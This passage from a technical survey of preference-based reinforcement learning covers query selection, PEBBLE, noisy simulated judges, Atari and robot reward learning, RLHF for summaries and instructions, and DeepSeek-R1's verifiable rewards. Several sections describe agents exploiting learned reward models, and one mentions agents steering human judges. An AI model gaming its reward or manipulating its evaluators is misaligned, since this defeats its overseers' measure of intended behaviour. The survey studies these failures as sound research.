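
The simulated judge's answers were based only on the true reward, yet robots trained with 1,400 of them did slightly better than robots trained with the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this happened because the reward model gives some credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. This follows from the loss, which raises the reward of every step in a preferred clip. Rahtz noticed something similar in Pong, where the learned reward seemed to rise a little whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives points only when a player misses.

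For human judges there is a further explanation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens if people judge clips by regret while the algorithm assumes that they add up rewards. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where V* is the best return available from state s and Q* is the best return available after taking action a there. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the grid task where every step costs 1 point, a step towards the goal and a step away from it both have a reward of −1. Their advantages are 0 and −2, because a step away wastes one move and needs another to undo it. An agent that receives the advantage as its reward can see at once which step was better.

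This is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential, so a perfectly learned advantage leaves the best policies unchanged. It also makes most of the reinforcement learning unnecessary, since the agent could take the action with the highest advantage, much as TAMER does. But if errors in the learned advantage make the rewards around a loop add up to a positive total, the agent may repeat the loop forever.

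People sometimes disagree with the written reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's true return shown above it to help them decide close cases. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. Such answers count as errors on a benchmark, but they are the information the designer wants for a task like the backflip.

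## Simulated robot arms: fewer comparisons and imperfect judges

Hundreds or thousands of comparisons are a lot to ask of someone teaching a robot at home or at work. Later researchers have tried to choose better questions and learn more from each answer, mostly in simulation and with a program judging in place of a person.

### Questions that rule out the most reward functions

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked with a simulated car driving among other vehicles. Their algorithm tracks the reward functions that could explain the judge's answers so far and chooses the question expected to eliminate the most of them.

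Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres and loses w points for every second it spends too close to another vehicle, where w could be anything from 0 to 10. The algorithm could ask whether getting 50 metres further is worth one second of tailgating. If the judge says yes, w is below 5, and if not, w is above 5, so either answer eliminates half the range. Asking about 90 metres would be less useful, because the judge would probably say yes, which would eliminate only the values above 9. Ten questions that each halve the range would leave less than a thousandth of it.

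When a reward function has several unknown weights, the possible reward functions fill a region of space, and the best question removes the most volume from it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes this method, called volume removal, as a popular way to choose questions. Because people make mistakes, Sadigh and colleagues treat reward functions that contradict an answer as less likely instead of deleting them.

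The algorithm also creates each question by computing two new trajectories that obey the car's dynamics, so it doesn't have to choose from recorded drives. In the driving simulations, it approached the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't create new trajectories.

This works best when a few features describe the task. A neural network has far too many weights to measure the volume of possible reward functions, so methods based on the 2017 Atari system need a rougher way to choose comparisons.

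### PEBBLE: explore first, then reuse everything

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the neural-network reward model and the short clips of the 2017 system but changed how the agent practises. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and comparing two clips of twitching reveals little about what the judge wants. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 time steps of exploration without any feedback. During this period the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

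$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here sᵏ is the k-th nearest state among those the robot has already visited. Before the algorithm rescales the rewards, a state 8 units from that neighbour earns ln 8, about 2.1, and one 2 units away earns ln 2, about 0.7. Delarboulas and colleagues had rewarded variety in a similar way, but PEBBLE does so only as a warm-up, so that the judge has varied behaviour to compare.

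PEBBLE then requests comparisons in batches. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons for a walking robot, it requests 140 every 20,000 time steps. It prioritizes pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50%, then fits the model to the answers in the usual way.

The third change is that PEBBLE reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. These cope well with a changing reward model but need a lot of practice. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores every step and learns from it repeatedly. However, the stored rewards go out of date. If early comparisons favour any contact with a door, the reward model might give 0.8 to a step in which a robot arm bumps into it. Later answers might lower that to 0.1, but the agent would go on learning from the stored 0.8.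 PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changes.

On a four-legged robot called Quadruped, relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploration improved it further. Choosing uncertain pairs also helped on Quadruped, but made little difference on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah.

On all three robots, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, using 1,400 answers from an error-free simulated judge. An updated version of the 2017 method could not match its own equivalent trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button.

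The robot arms needed many more comparisons, though. Lee and colleagues allowed 2,500 to 10,000 for four of the tasks, and 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer, so 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) again reduced the number of comparisons needed by also training the reward model to predict what happens after each action. This extra training requires no judge, so the model can learn from all the robot's experience as well as from the compared clips. They scored each method by its average performance throughout training, as a percentage of what an agent achieves with the true reward. With 50 comparisons, their method scored 83% on Quadruped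 and 66% on Walker, compared with 38% and 21% for PEBBLE alone.

They describe this as matching earlier methods that used 500 answers. That is true of Quadruped, where PEBBLE scored 56% with 500 answers, but somewhat generous for Walker, where PEBBLE scored 74%. The gains on robot arms were smaller. With 2,500 answers, the score rose from 37% to 49% for pressing a button and from 15% to 21% for sweeping.

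### What happens when the judge is unreliable

The simulated judge in the original PEBBLE experiments never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark with more fallible judges, all variations on one formula:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(G_1-G_2)\right)}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^i_t,a^i_t)$$

H is the length of the segment, r is the hidden true reward, and β sets how reliably the judge picks the segment with the higher score. The perfect judge has an infinite β and a γ of 1. Each of the others has one flaw:

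- The noisy judge has a β of 1, so it picks a segment that is 1 point better 73% of the time.
- The short-sighted judge has a γ of 0.9, which gives more weight to the end of the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The mistaken judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The skipping judge refuses to answer if both clips are poor, meaning that each earns less than a tenth of the agent's current average for a clip of that length.
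- The undecided judge calls a tie if the two returns differ by less than the same amount.

*B-Pref* reports its scores only as graphs, but *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) gives numbers for PEBBLE under all these kinds of judge. The table shows average performance over training as a percentage of performance with the true reward.

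| Judge | Walker (1,000 answers) | Quadruped (2,000) | Button Press (20,000) | Sweep Into (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85 | 94 | 72 | 53 |
| Noisy | 81 | 56 | 72 | 47 |
| Short-sighted | 79 | 93 | 68 | 47 |
| Mistaken | 76 | 55 | 57 | 26 |
| Skipping | 85 | 100 | 75 | 52 |
| Undecided | 88 | 110 | 77 | 51 |

The standard deviations across runs range from 13 to 28 points, so the smaller differences mean little. The skipping judge here drops 10% of pairs at random, while the one in *B-Pref* drops pairs in which both clips are poor.

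Wrong answers reduce performance the most. Compared with the perfect judge, the mistaken judge lowers performance by 11% on Walker, 21% on Button Press, 41% on Quadruped and 51% on Sweep Into. The short-sighted judge never lowers it by more than about 11%. Ties and skipped questions do no clear harm, and *B-Pref* found both more useful than perfect answers on Quadruped. A tie may help because it keeps the reward model from fitting a trivial difference.

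The noisy judge reduces performance by 40% on Quadruped but not at all on Button Press. This may be because the judge's error rate depends on the scale of the hidden reward, and so can differ considerably between tasks. Multiplying every reward by ten would turn a 1-point difference into a 10-point difference, which the same judge would almost never get wrong.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily compensate for mistakes. On Quadruped, going from 500 to 2,000 answers raised the score from 56% to 94% with the perfect judge, but only from 48% to 55% with the judge that was wrong 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried training the reward model as if each answer were 95% certain, but this helped only marginally. A 10% error rate is not unusually high, since the experts in the study mentioned earlier made mistakes slightly more often.

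### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The mistaken judge is equally likely to get an easy pair and a hard pair wrong, whereas people presumably make more mistakes on clips that look alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated judges whose errors depend on the behaviour in the clips. In one example, the probability of a wrong answer is

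$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert \tau_1-\tau_2\rVert^2}\right)$$

so the judge errs 25% of the time if the trajectories are 2 units apart and 4% of the time if they are 5 units apart. Other judges make errors related to the size of the forces in the robot's joints, or on the pairs about which the reward model is least certain.

Li and colleagues tested error rates from 10% to 40% on three walking and running robots, with further tests on robot arms. They paid particular attention to RIME, a leading method for detecting and removing wrong answers. RIME did much worse under some of these patterns, and methods that didn't try to remove errors outperformed it in most settings. Consistent errors are harder to spot than random ones because they can look like a real preference instead of contradicting the other answers. On Walker, however, errors related to joint forces were easier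 to detect than random ones.

Some of these judges also make errors that a confused person wouldn't. Under the formula above, a judge is always wrong about trajectories less than 1 unit apart, while a person who couldn't tell them apart would guess and be right half the time.

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, are another possible judge. In the 2024 system RL-VLM-F, such a model compares images of the agent's behaviour using a written description of the task, so people don't have to answer thousands of questions. According to Li and colleagues, these models' errors resemble feature-dependent errors, perhaps because the models give more weight to what is most visible than to what matters for the task. If so, filters designed for random errors may miss them.

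### Learning from segments without a reward model

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, avoid fitting a reward model at all. Several judges compare the same two segments, and the algorithm converts the proportion p who prefer the first into an estimated difference in value:

$$D = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If eight judges out of ten prefer the first segment, D is about 1.39. The algorithm then makes the actions in that segment more likely, or less likely if D is negative. The change grows with the size of D, but the algorithm limits how far the policy can move. The evolutionary search in the cancer simulation also learned a policy directly from comparisons, but SP3O calculates which way to change the policy instead of trying random variations. Unlike many earlier methods of this kind, SP3O allows the two segments to start in different states and actions to have random outcomes.

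The judges in this model also consider how well the agent is likely to do after the segment ends, so when segments are very short, the comparison depends mainly on the judges' forecasts. Long segments can make the estimate very sensitive to small changes in the policy, because the algorithm reuses segments from a slightly older policy and corrects for the difference by multiplying one ratio per step. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each action, the product over 50 steps is about 11.

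In simulated robot control and language-model training, SP3O beat three other methods in most settings, and its advantage was larger on longer tasks. None of the three fits a separate reward model, so this comparison doesn't show whether SP3O needs fewer answers than PEBBLE. SP3O needs several answers for each pair, and it needs new comparisons whenever it replaces the policy that produced the segments, whereas a reward model can score new behaviour without new comparisons. If all ten judges agree, the formula gives an infinite D, so a practical version has to cap it.

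### Recovering a reward that somebody already wrote

Most of the figures above come from simulated judges that base their preferences on a hidden reward function, which is also used to score the algorithm. These figures measure how well an algorithm recovers an existing reward function, but PbRL is mainly meant for teaching tasks that don't have one.

Simulated judges save people time. A single Button Press entry in the table above represents ten runs of 20,000 answers each, which would take a person roughly 170 to 280 hours in total. A known reward also allows every method to be scored by the same objective measure. But that reward can be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that the simulated robot Walker could get the maximum score while walking on only one leg. A perfect simulated judge would approve of this gait, and the benchmark would count it as a complete success. With 200 answers from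 people, the robot learned to walk on both legs.

The benchmark also makes learning easier than it would be in practice. *B-Pref* uses tasks in which the robot receives frequent rewards and direct readings of its own position and movement. When Metcalf and colleagues gave the algorithm images instead, PEBBLE's score on Walker with 500 answers fell from 74% to 11%. *B-Pref* also tuned each algorithm separately for each task, presumably by checking the true reward, which someone teaching a new task would not have. Even the noisy judge makes errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and people may not.

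There is much less evidence from human judges. In the 2017 Atari experiments, human answers were often less useful than simulated ones. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues acted as the judges and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200 answers and Hopper to do a backflip with 50, compared with the 900 that Christiano and colleagues had needed for the backflip. These are large reductions in human input for tasks without a standard reward, but the judges knew how the algorithm worked, the evidence of success is again video, and none of the demonstrations involved a robot arm.

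Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study of their driving method, in which different people's answers led to similar reward functions. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, asked 15 people to teach a physical robot arm. Their demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions, and their comparisons then refined the result. Participants thought this robot learned what they wanted better than one trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which used demonstrations alone. This is a better test for a task without a known reward, because the people who wanted the behaviour also judged the outcome. But every participant gave demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how many comparisons a person would need to teach a robot arm without demonstrations.

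## Learned rewards that agents exploit

A reward model is a reward function, so an agent can exploit its mistakes, just as the agent controlling the simulated bicycle exploited a mistake in a hand-written reward. Nobody has to choose the reward values by hand, but much of the design problem moves to deciding which behaviour the judge sees, what information the reward model receives and how the algorithm interprets the judge's answers.

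The endless Pong rallies of 2017 are an early example. Christiano and colleagues had collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played badly, so the clips presumably showed many lost points and few won ones. The reward model captured only part of the goal, avoiding lost points, which became a problem once the agent could return every ball.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the 2017 system to games in which random play makes little progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past several hazards before earning any points, so a judge usually has no reason to prefer one clip of a beginner over another. Their agent therefore began by imitating three to nine recorded games by an expert. A judge then compared 500 pairs of clips of the resulting play,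 and another 6,300 pairs over 50 million steps of training. In some runs, the algorithm also paired early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and automatically recorded the expert's as better.

In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game score. The table gives average scores for agents trained on these comparisons and for agents trained with the same learning algorithm on the true score.

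| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Adding comparisons improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where they made performance much worse unless the algorithm also used the automatic comparisons. Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played it rather poorly.

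The worst result was in Seaquest, partly because the experimenters had set a penalty too low. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. As in 2017, the agent did not see when a game ended, and the simulated judge's reward included a small penalty for it instead. The agent never learned to surface, because the extra time it could spend shooting enemies was worth more than the penalty. The driving rewards with small crash penalties had the same flaw. Comparisons also made it hard to learn how valuable it was to bring rescued divers to the surface, because the judge only picks the larger reward and so gives the same answer for 10 against 11 as for 10 against 100.

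### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In example runs of these three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed.

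The reward models had looked reasonably good beforehand. In most games, predicted and true reward agreed well over 1,000 steps. They agreed less closely over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues think that agents exploited the reward models' imprecise timing. For example, if a reward model gives credit slightly before the agent picks up an object, the agent can collect reward by repeatedly approaching the object and retreating.

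The original agents had not got stuck in such behaviour because the judge kept seeing clips of their current behaviour. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips and the judge could rate it lower. Even so, the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the judge's answers were wrong.

### Too little data where the agent ends up

The frozen models isolate the effect of missing data fairly well. The simulated judge added up true rewards without error, so neither careless answers nor wrong assumptions about the judge can explain the failures. The comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the original agent's experience, and they followed that agent's progress. A new agent could progress differently and reach behaviour that no comparison had covered.

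Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences of scale and potential-based shaping. On behaviour like that in the training data, a large reward model was closer to the true reward than a small one (0.210 versus 0.233). On the behaviour that agents reached during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.707 versus 0.598). A designer who chose between them by testing on more data of the original kind would have picked the model that was less accurate on the behaviour agents reached.

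### Features that only correlate with the judge's choices

Tien and colleagues also studied what reward models learn from plentiful, error-free comparisons. Their main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and two assistive tasks, in which a robot feeds a person or scratches their itch. For each task, they recorded 324 trajectories of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random some of the time. A program then compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task.

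| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failing policy above the successful one. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore optimized the reward it was given, but the learned reward was wrong.

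In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for lower *signed* distances between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. Suppose the true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d, where d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres. The two rewards are equal until the spoon passes the mouth. At 10 cm past it, d is −10, so the true reward is −10 but the learned reward is +10. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon past the person's head.

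The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The reward model's training data contained a slight correlation between speed and reward, so the arm could get a high predicted reward by spinning very fast.

These failures also involve missing data, since a few clips of a spoon behind somebody's head would have broken the correlation. But the choice of inputs also has a separate effect. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, from the Reacher reward model, performance improved drastically with the same comparisons. Removing inputs did not work for feeding, because the misleading input was also relevant to the task.

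Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information.

For itch scratching, performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement, which meant writing much of the reward by hand. Collecting more comparisons, using a larger network and removing irrelevant inputs were not enough.

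Learned rewards are safer when the goal is simple. The reward for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, depends almost entirely on forward speed, and a reward model trained on 7,140 comparisons was roughly aligned with it.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this problem to a known failure in the game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. They can make this mistake even though they receive the true reward throughout training, so even a perfect reward model would not rule it out.

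### A wrong model of the judge

The judges in these tests added up true rewards, exactly as the standard formula assumes. Knox and colleagues, who argue that people judge by regret instead, define the regret of a segment in a task without randomness as

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where V* is again the best return available from a state, so regret is what the segment's actions cost compared with perfect play.

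They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts out safe and drives toward the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In clip B, the car starts where the best it can do is scrape the wall, and it does so before driving clear. Suppose a scrape subtracts 1 point from the reward, a crash subtracts 4, and nothing else affects it.

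| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 | −1 |
| Best return from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Best return from the end | −4 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 4) = 4 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

If the judge compares the clips by summed reward, the probability of choosing clip A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the judge compares them by regret, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2%.

Most people would presumably choose B. An algorithm that assumes people compare clips by their summed reward can attribute this choice only to the rewards inside the clips, so it raises the reward for scraping a wall above the reward for driving towards one. After enough such answers, an agent might learn to scrape walls on purpose.

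Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who had first learned the delivery task's rewards as sums of money. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model assigned a probability of roughly 57% to the choice a person made, and the summed-reward model roughly 54%. Regret describes the choices better, but much of what people chose remains unexplained.

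How much the wrong model hurt performance depended on the amount of data. With several hundred comparisons or more, both the summed-reward model and the regret model led to near-optimal policies, while with fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without these it produced policies worse than acting at random.

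The contractors in the Atari experiments also gave answers that didn't match the game score. In Pong and Breakout, they preferred hitting the ball to scoring. Returning a ball is a good decision even when it earns no points, so regret could explain these answers. The algorithm turned them into a reward for every hit, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down deaths, which the game score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. The contractors also made ordinary mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, which made little difference in most games but did significant harm in this one.

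### What no number of comparisons can settle

Some reward functions would remain indistinguishable even if a judge compared everything the agent could do, any number of times. Skalse and colleagues worked out which ones for several kinds of comparison:

| What the judge compares | Differences between rewards that stay invisible |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
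| Whole trajectories from the start, with Bradley–Terry errors | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for steps the agent cannot reach |
| Whole trajectories from the start, without errors | All of these, multiplication by a positive constant, and possibly more |
| Gambles between whole trajectories, without errors | The same shaping, unreachable steps and multiplication by a positive constant, but nothing more |

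Equally long segments, the usual choice in practice, also leave the zero point of reward open.

Shaping a reward or multiplying it by a positive constant does no harm, because the best policies stay the same. When chance affects the results, comparisons of definite outcomes can be inadequate even if they contain no errors, as in the earlier gamble on a prize of 9 or 11. Comparing gambles directly solves that problem.

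The rewards predicted for unreachable steps matter when the agent moves to an environment where it can reach them. Suppose the cleaning robot learns its reward in a building where the door to the stairs is always locked. A reward of −100 for driving onto the stairs fits the comparisons as well as a reward of +100. If somebody unlocks the door, the robot's behaviour near the stairs depends on whatever its reward model happens to predict. Collecting more comparisons while the door was locked would not have helped.

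Tien and colleagues' reward models failed well short of these theoretical limits, because their comparisons left out behaviour that the agents could reach.

### Asking again

Continuing to ask for preferences during training is the best-supported remedy for missing data. It prevented persistent exploitation in the Atari experiments, but not in Tien and colleagues' preliminary test. They alternated 50 times between improving the policy and updating the reward model, each time comparing ten new trajectories with one another and with the original ones. The reward model still predicted comparisons accurately, but the policies still performed badly.

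Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model to follow instructions, with a much larger reward model as the judge. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and used it to train the language model. The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some exploitation remained after four.

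The details made a large difference. Training worked best when it kept every old comparison and restarted the policy from the original language model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering after severely exploiting a reward model. The Atari agents did recover without restarting, perhaps because their reward model was updated 500 times during training instead of four.

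Asking more questions helps less when the judge's errors are the main problem. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether human feedback can solve misaligned objectives, since an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement or to steer the judge towards answers that are easier to satisfy. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, further answers reinforce it. Filtering out bad answers is also unreliable in such cases, as Li and colleagues found in 2026 with simulated judges whose errors followed a pattern.

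### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 2 and 1, and all give another answer a 3. The first answer has the higher average, 4 against 3. A pessimistic algorithm uses the lowest score instead, so it ranks the second answer higher, 3 against 1.

Wolf and colleagues tried both rules, averaging and taking the lowest score, on the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging did not significantly improve on using the latest model alone. Taking the lowest score worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, and by the fourth round its results came close to those from pooling all the comparisons. Averaging also worked better with the larger models. Both rules require a lot of computation because every model has to score every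 answer.

Pessimism also depends on the models making different mistakes. If they had all learned from the same feeding data that the spoon should keep moving forwards, even the lowest score would be too high.

Another cautious approach is to penalise the agent for straying from the behaviour in the training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and used its output to set a penalty, which they subtracted from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The classifier stayed fixed while the agent trained, so the agent could exploit the classifier's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

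## Language models: learned rewards, checkable answers and generated reward code

Training language models from preferences has a standard penalty similar to the one Tien and colleagues put on unfamiliar behaviour, though theirs did not prevent their robots' failures. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate existing text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a harmless synonym.

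### Why preferences suited text

Nobody has a formula for a good summary. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. "The dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" contain the same words, so counting shared words can't tell them apart. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with the choices of hired judges. ROUGE matched the judges' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from models trained on human feedback.

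The researchers therefore learned a reward instead. They started with a model that could already imitate the summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. Judges made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of the same post, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the judges' choices, using the usual cross-entropy loss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

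A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the language model to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where x is the post, y is the summary, r is the reward model's score, and the fraction compares how likely the new model and the starting model are to write that summary. If the new model is 20 times as likely to write it and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. This keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The penalty comes directly from the two models' probabilities, so there is no separate classifier to exploit.

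The reward comes once, at the end, so training can treat the whole text as one action by one agent. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call this a bandit environment, in which the model receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets a reward, and the episode ends. This avoids several difficulties with robots and games. The judge sees the complete behaviour instead of a two-second clip, and the unknown zero point of the reward does no harm because every episode is a single action. But the simplification ignores everything that happens after the reply, including what the user writes next.

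People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over imitation. The judging also took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues did not have the resources to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations.

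A little optimisation against the learned reward improved the summaries, but too much made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Optimising ROUGE also eventually made summaries worse, and their quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to many kinds of instructions. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example replies for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's replies to another 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine replies, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they treated each ranking as a single training example.

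Judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, one of a family called InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, judges chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks that required using only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time.

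Preferences were so useful partly because most of the customers' prompts were open-ended. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, which are easier to score automatically. But the contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers.

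### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives the reward. This suits problems that don't need a judge, such as maths problems with a single numerical answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. The program rewarded correct answers, which it checked against the known solution or, for code, by running a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

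DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have needed more computation and complicated the process.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

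Suppose four answers earn 1 and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the algorithm learns nothing from them.

Such a sparse reward would be useless to an agent learning Montezuma's Revenge from scratch, but R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned a great deal from existing text. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

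The checks covered only correctness and format, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. So DeepSeek combined rule-based and learned rewards in its full model, R1. It kept the rule-based checks for maths, code and logic, and added a rule-based reward for the share of words in the right language. For general requests, a reward model scored how helpful the reply was. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another language model. The judge scored each pair four times with the replies in random order, and DeepSeek balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies so that the reward model would not favour replies just for being long. A second reward model scored safety.

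DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) instead attributes the order to the model's reasoning skills, which were fragile and needed to be solid before DeepSeek introduced preference rewards.

In the final stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two tests of general helpfulness, while its performance in maths and code improved only slightly. The ArenaHard result may overstate the model's helpfulness, because DeepSeek used that benchmark's prompt format to collect the preferences.

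Some systems described in 2026 combine the two kinds in a single reward. The designer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and a language model judges which of them a reply meets. The criteria for a medical reply might be that it mentions side effects and says when to see a doctor. The model can make mistakes when it applies the criteria.

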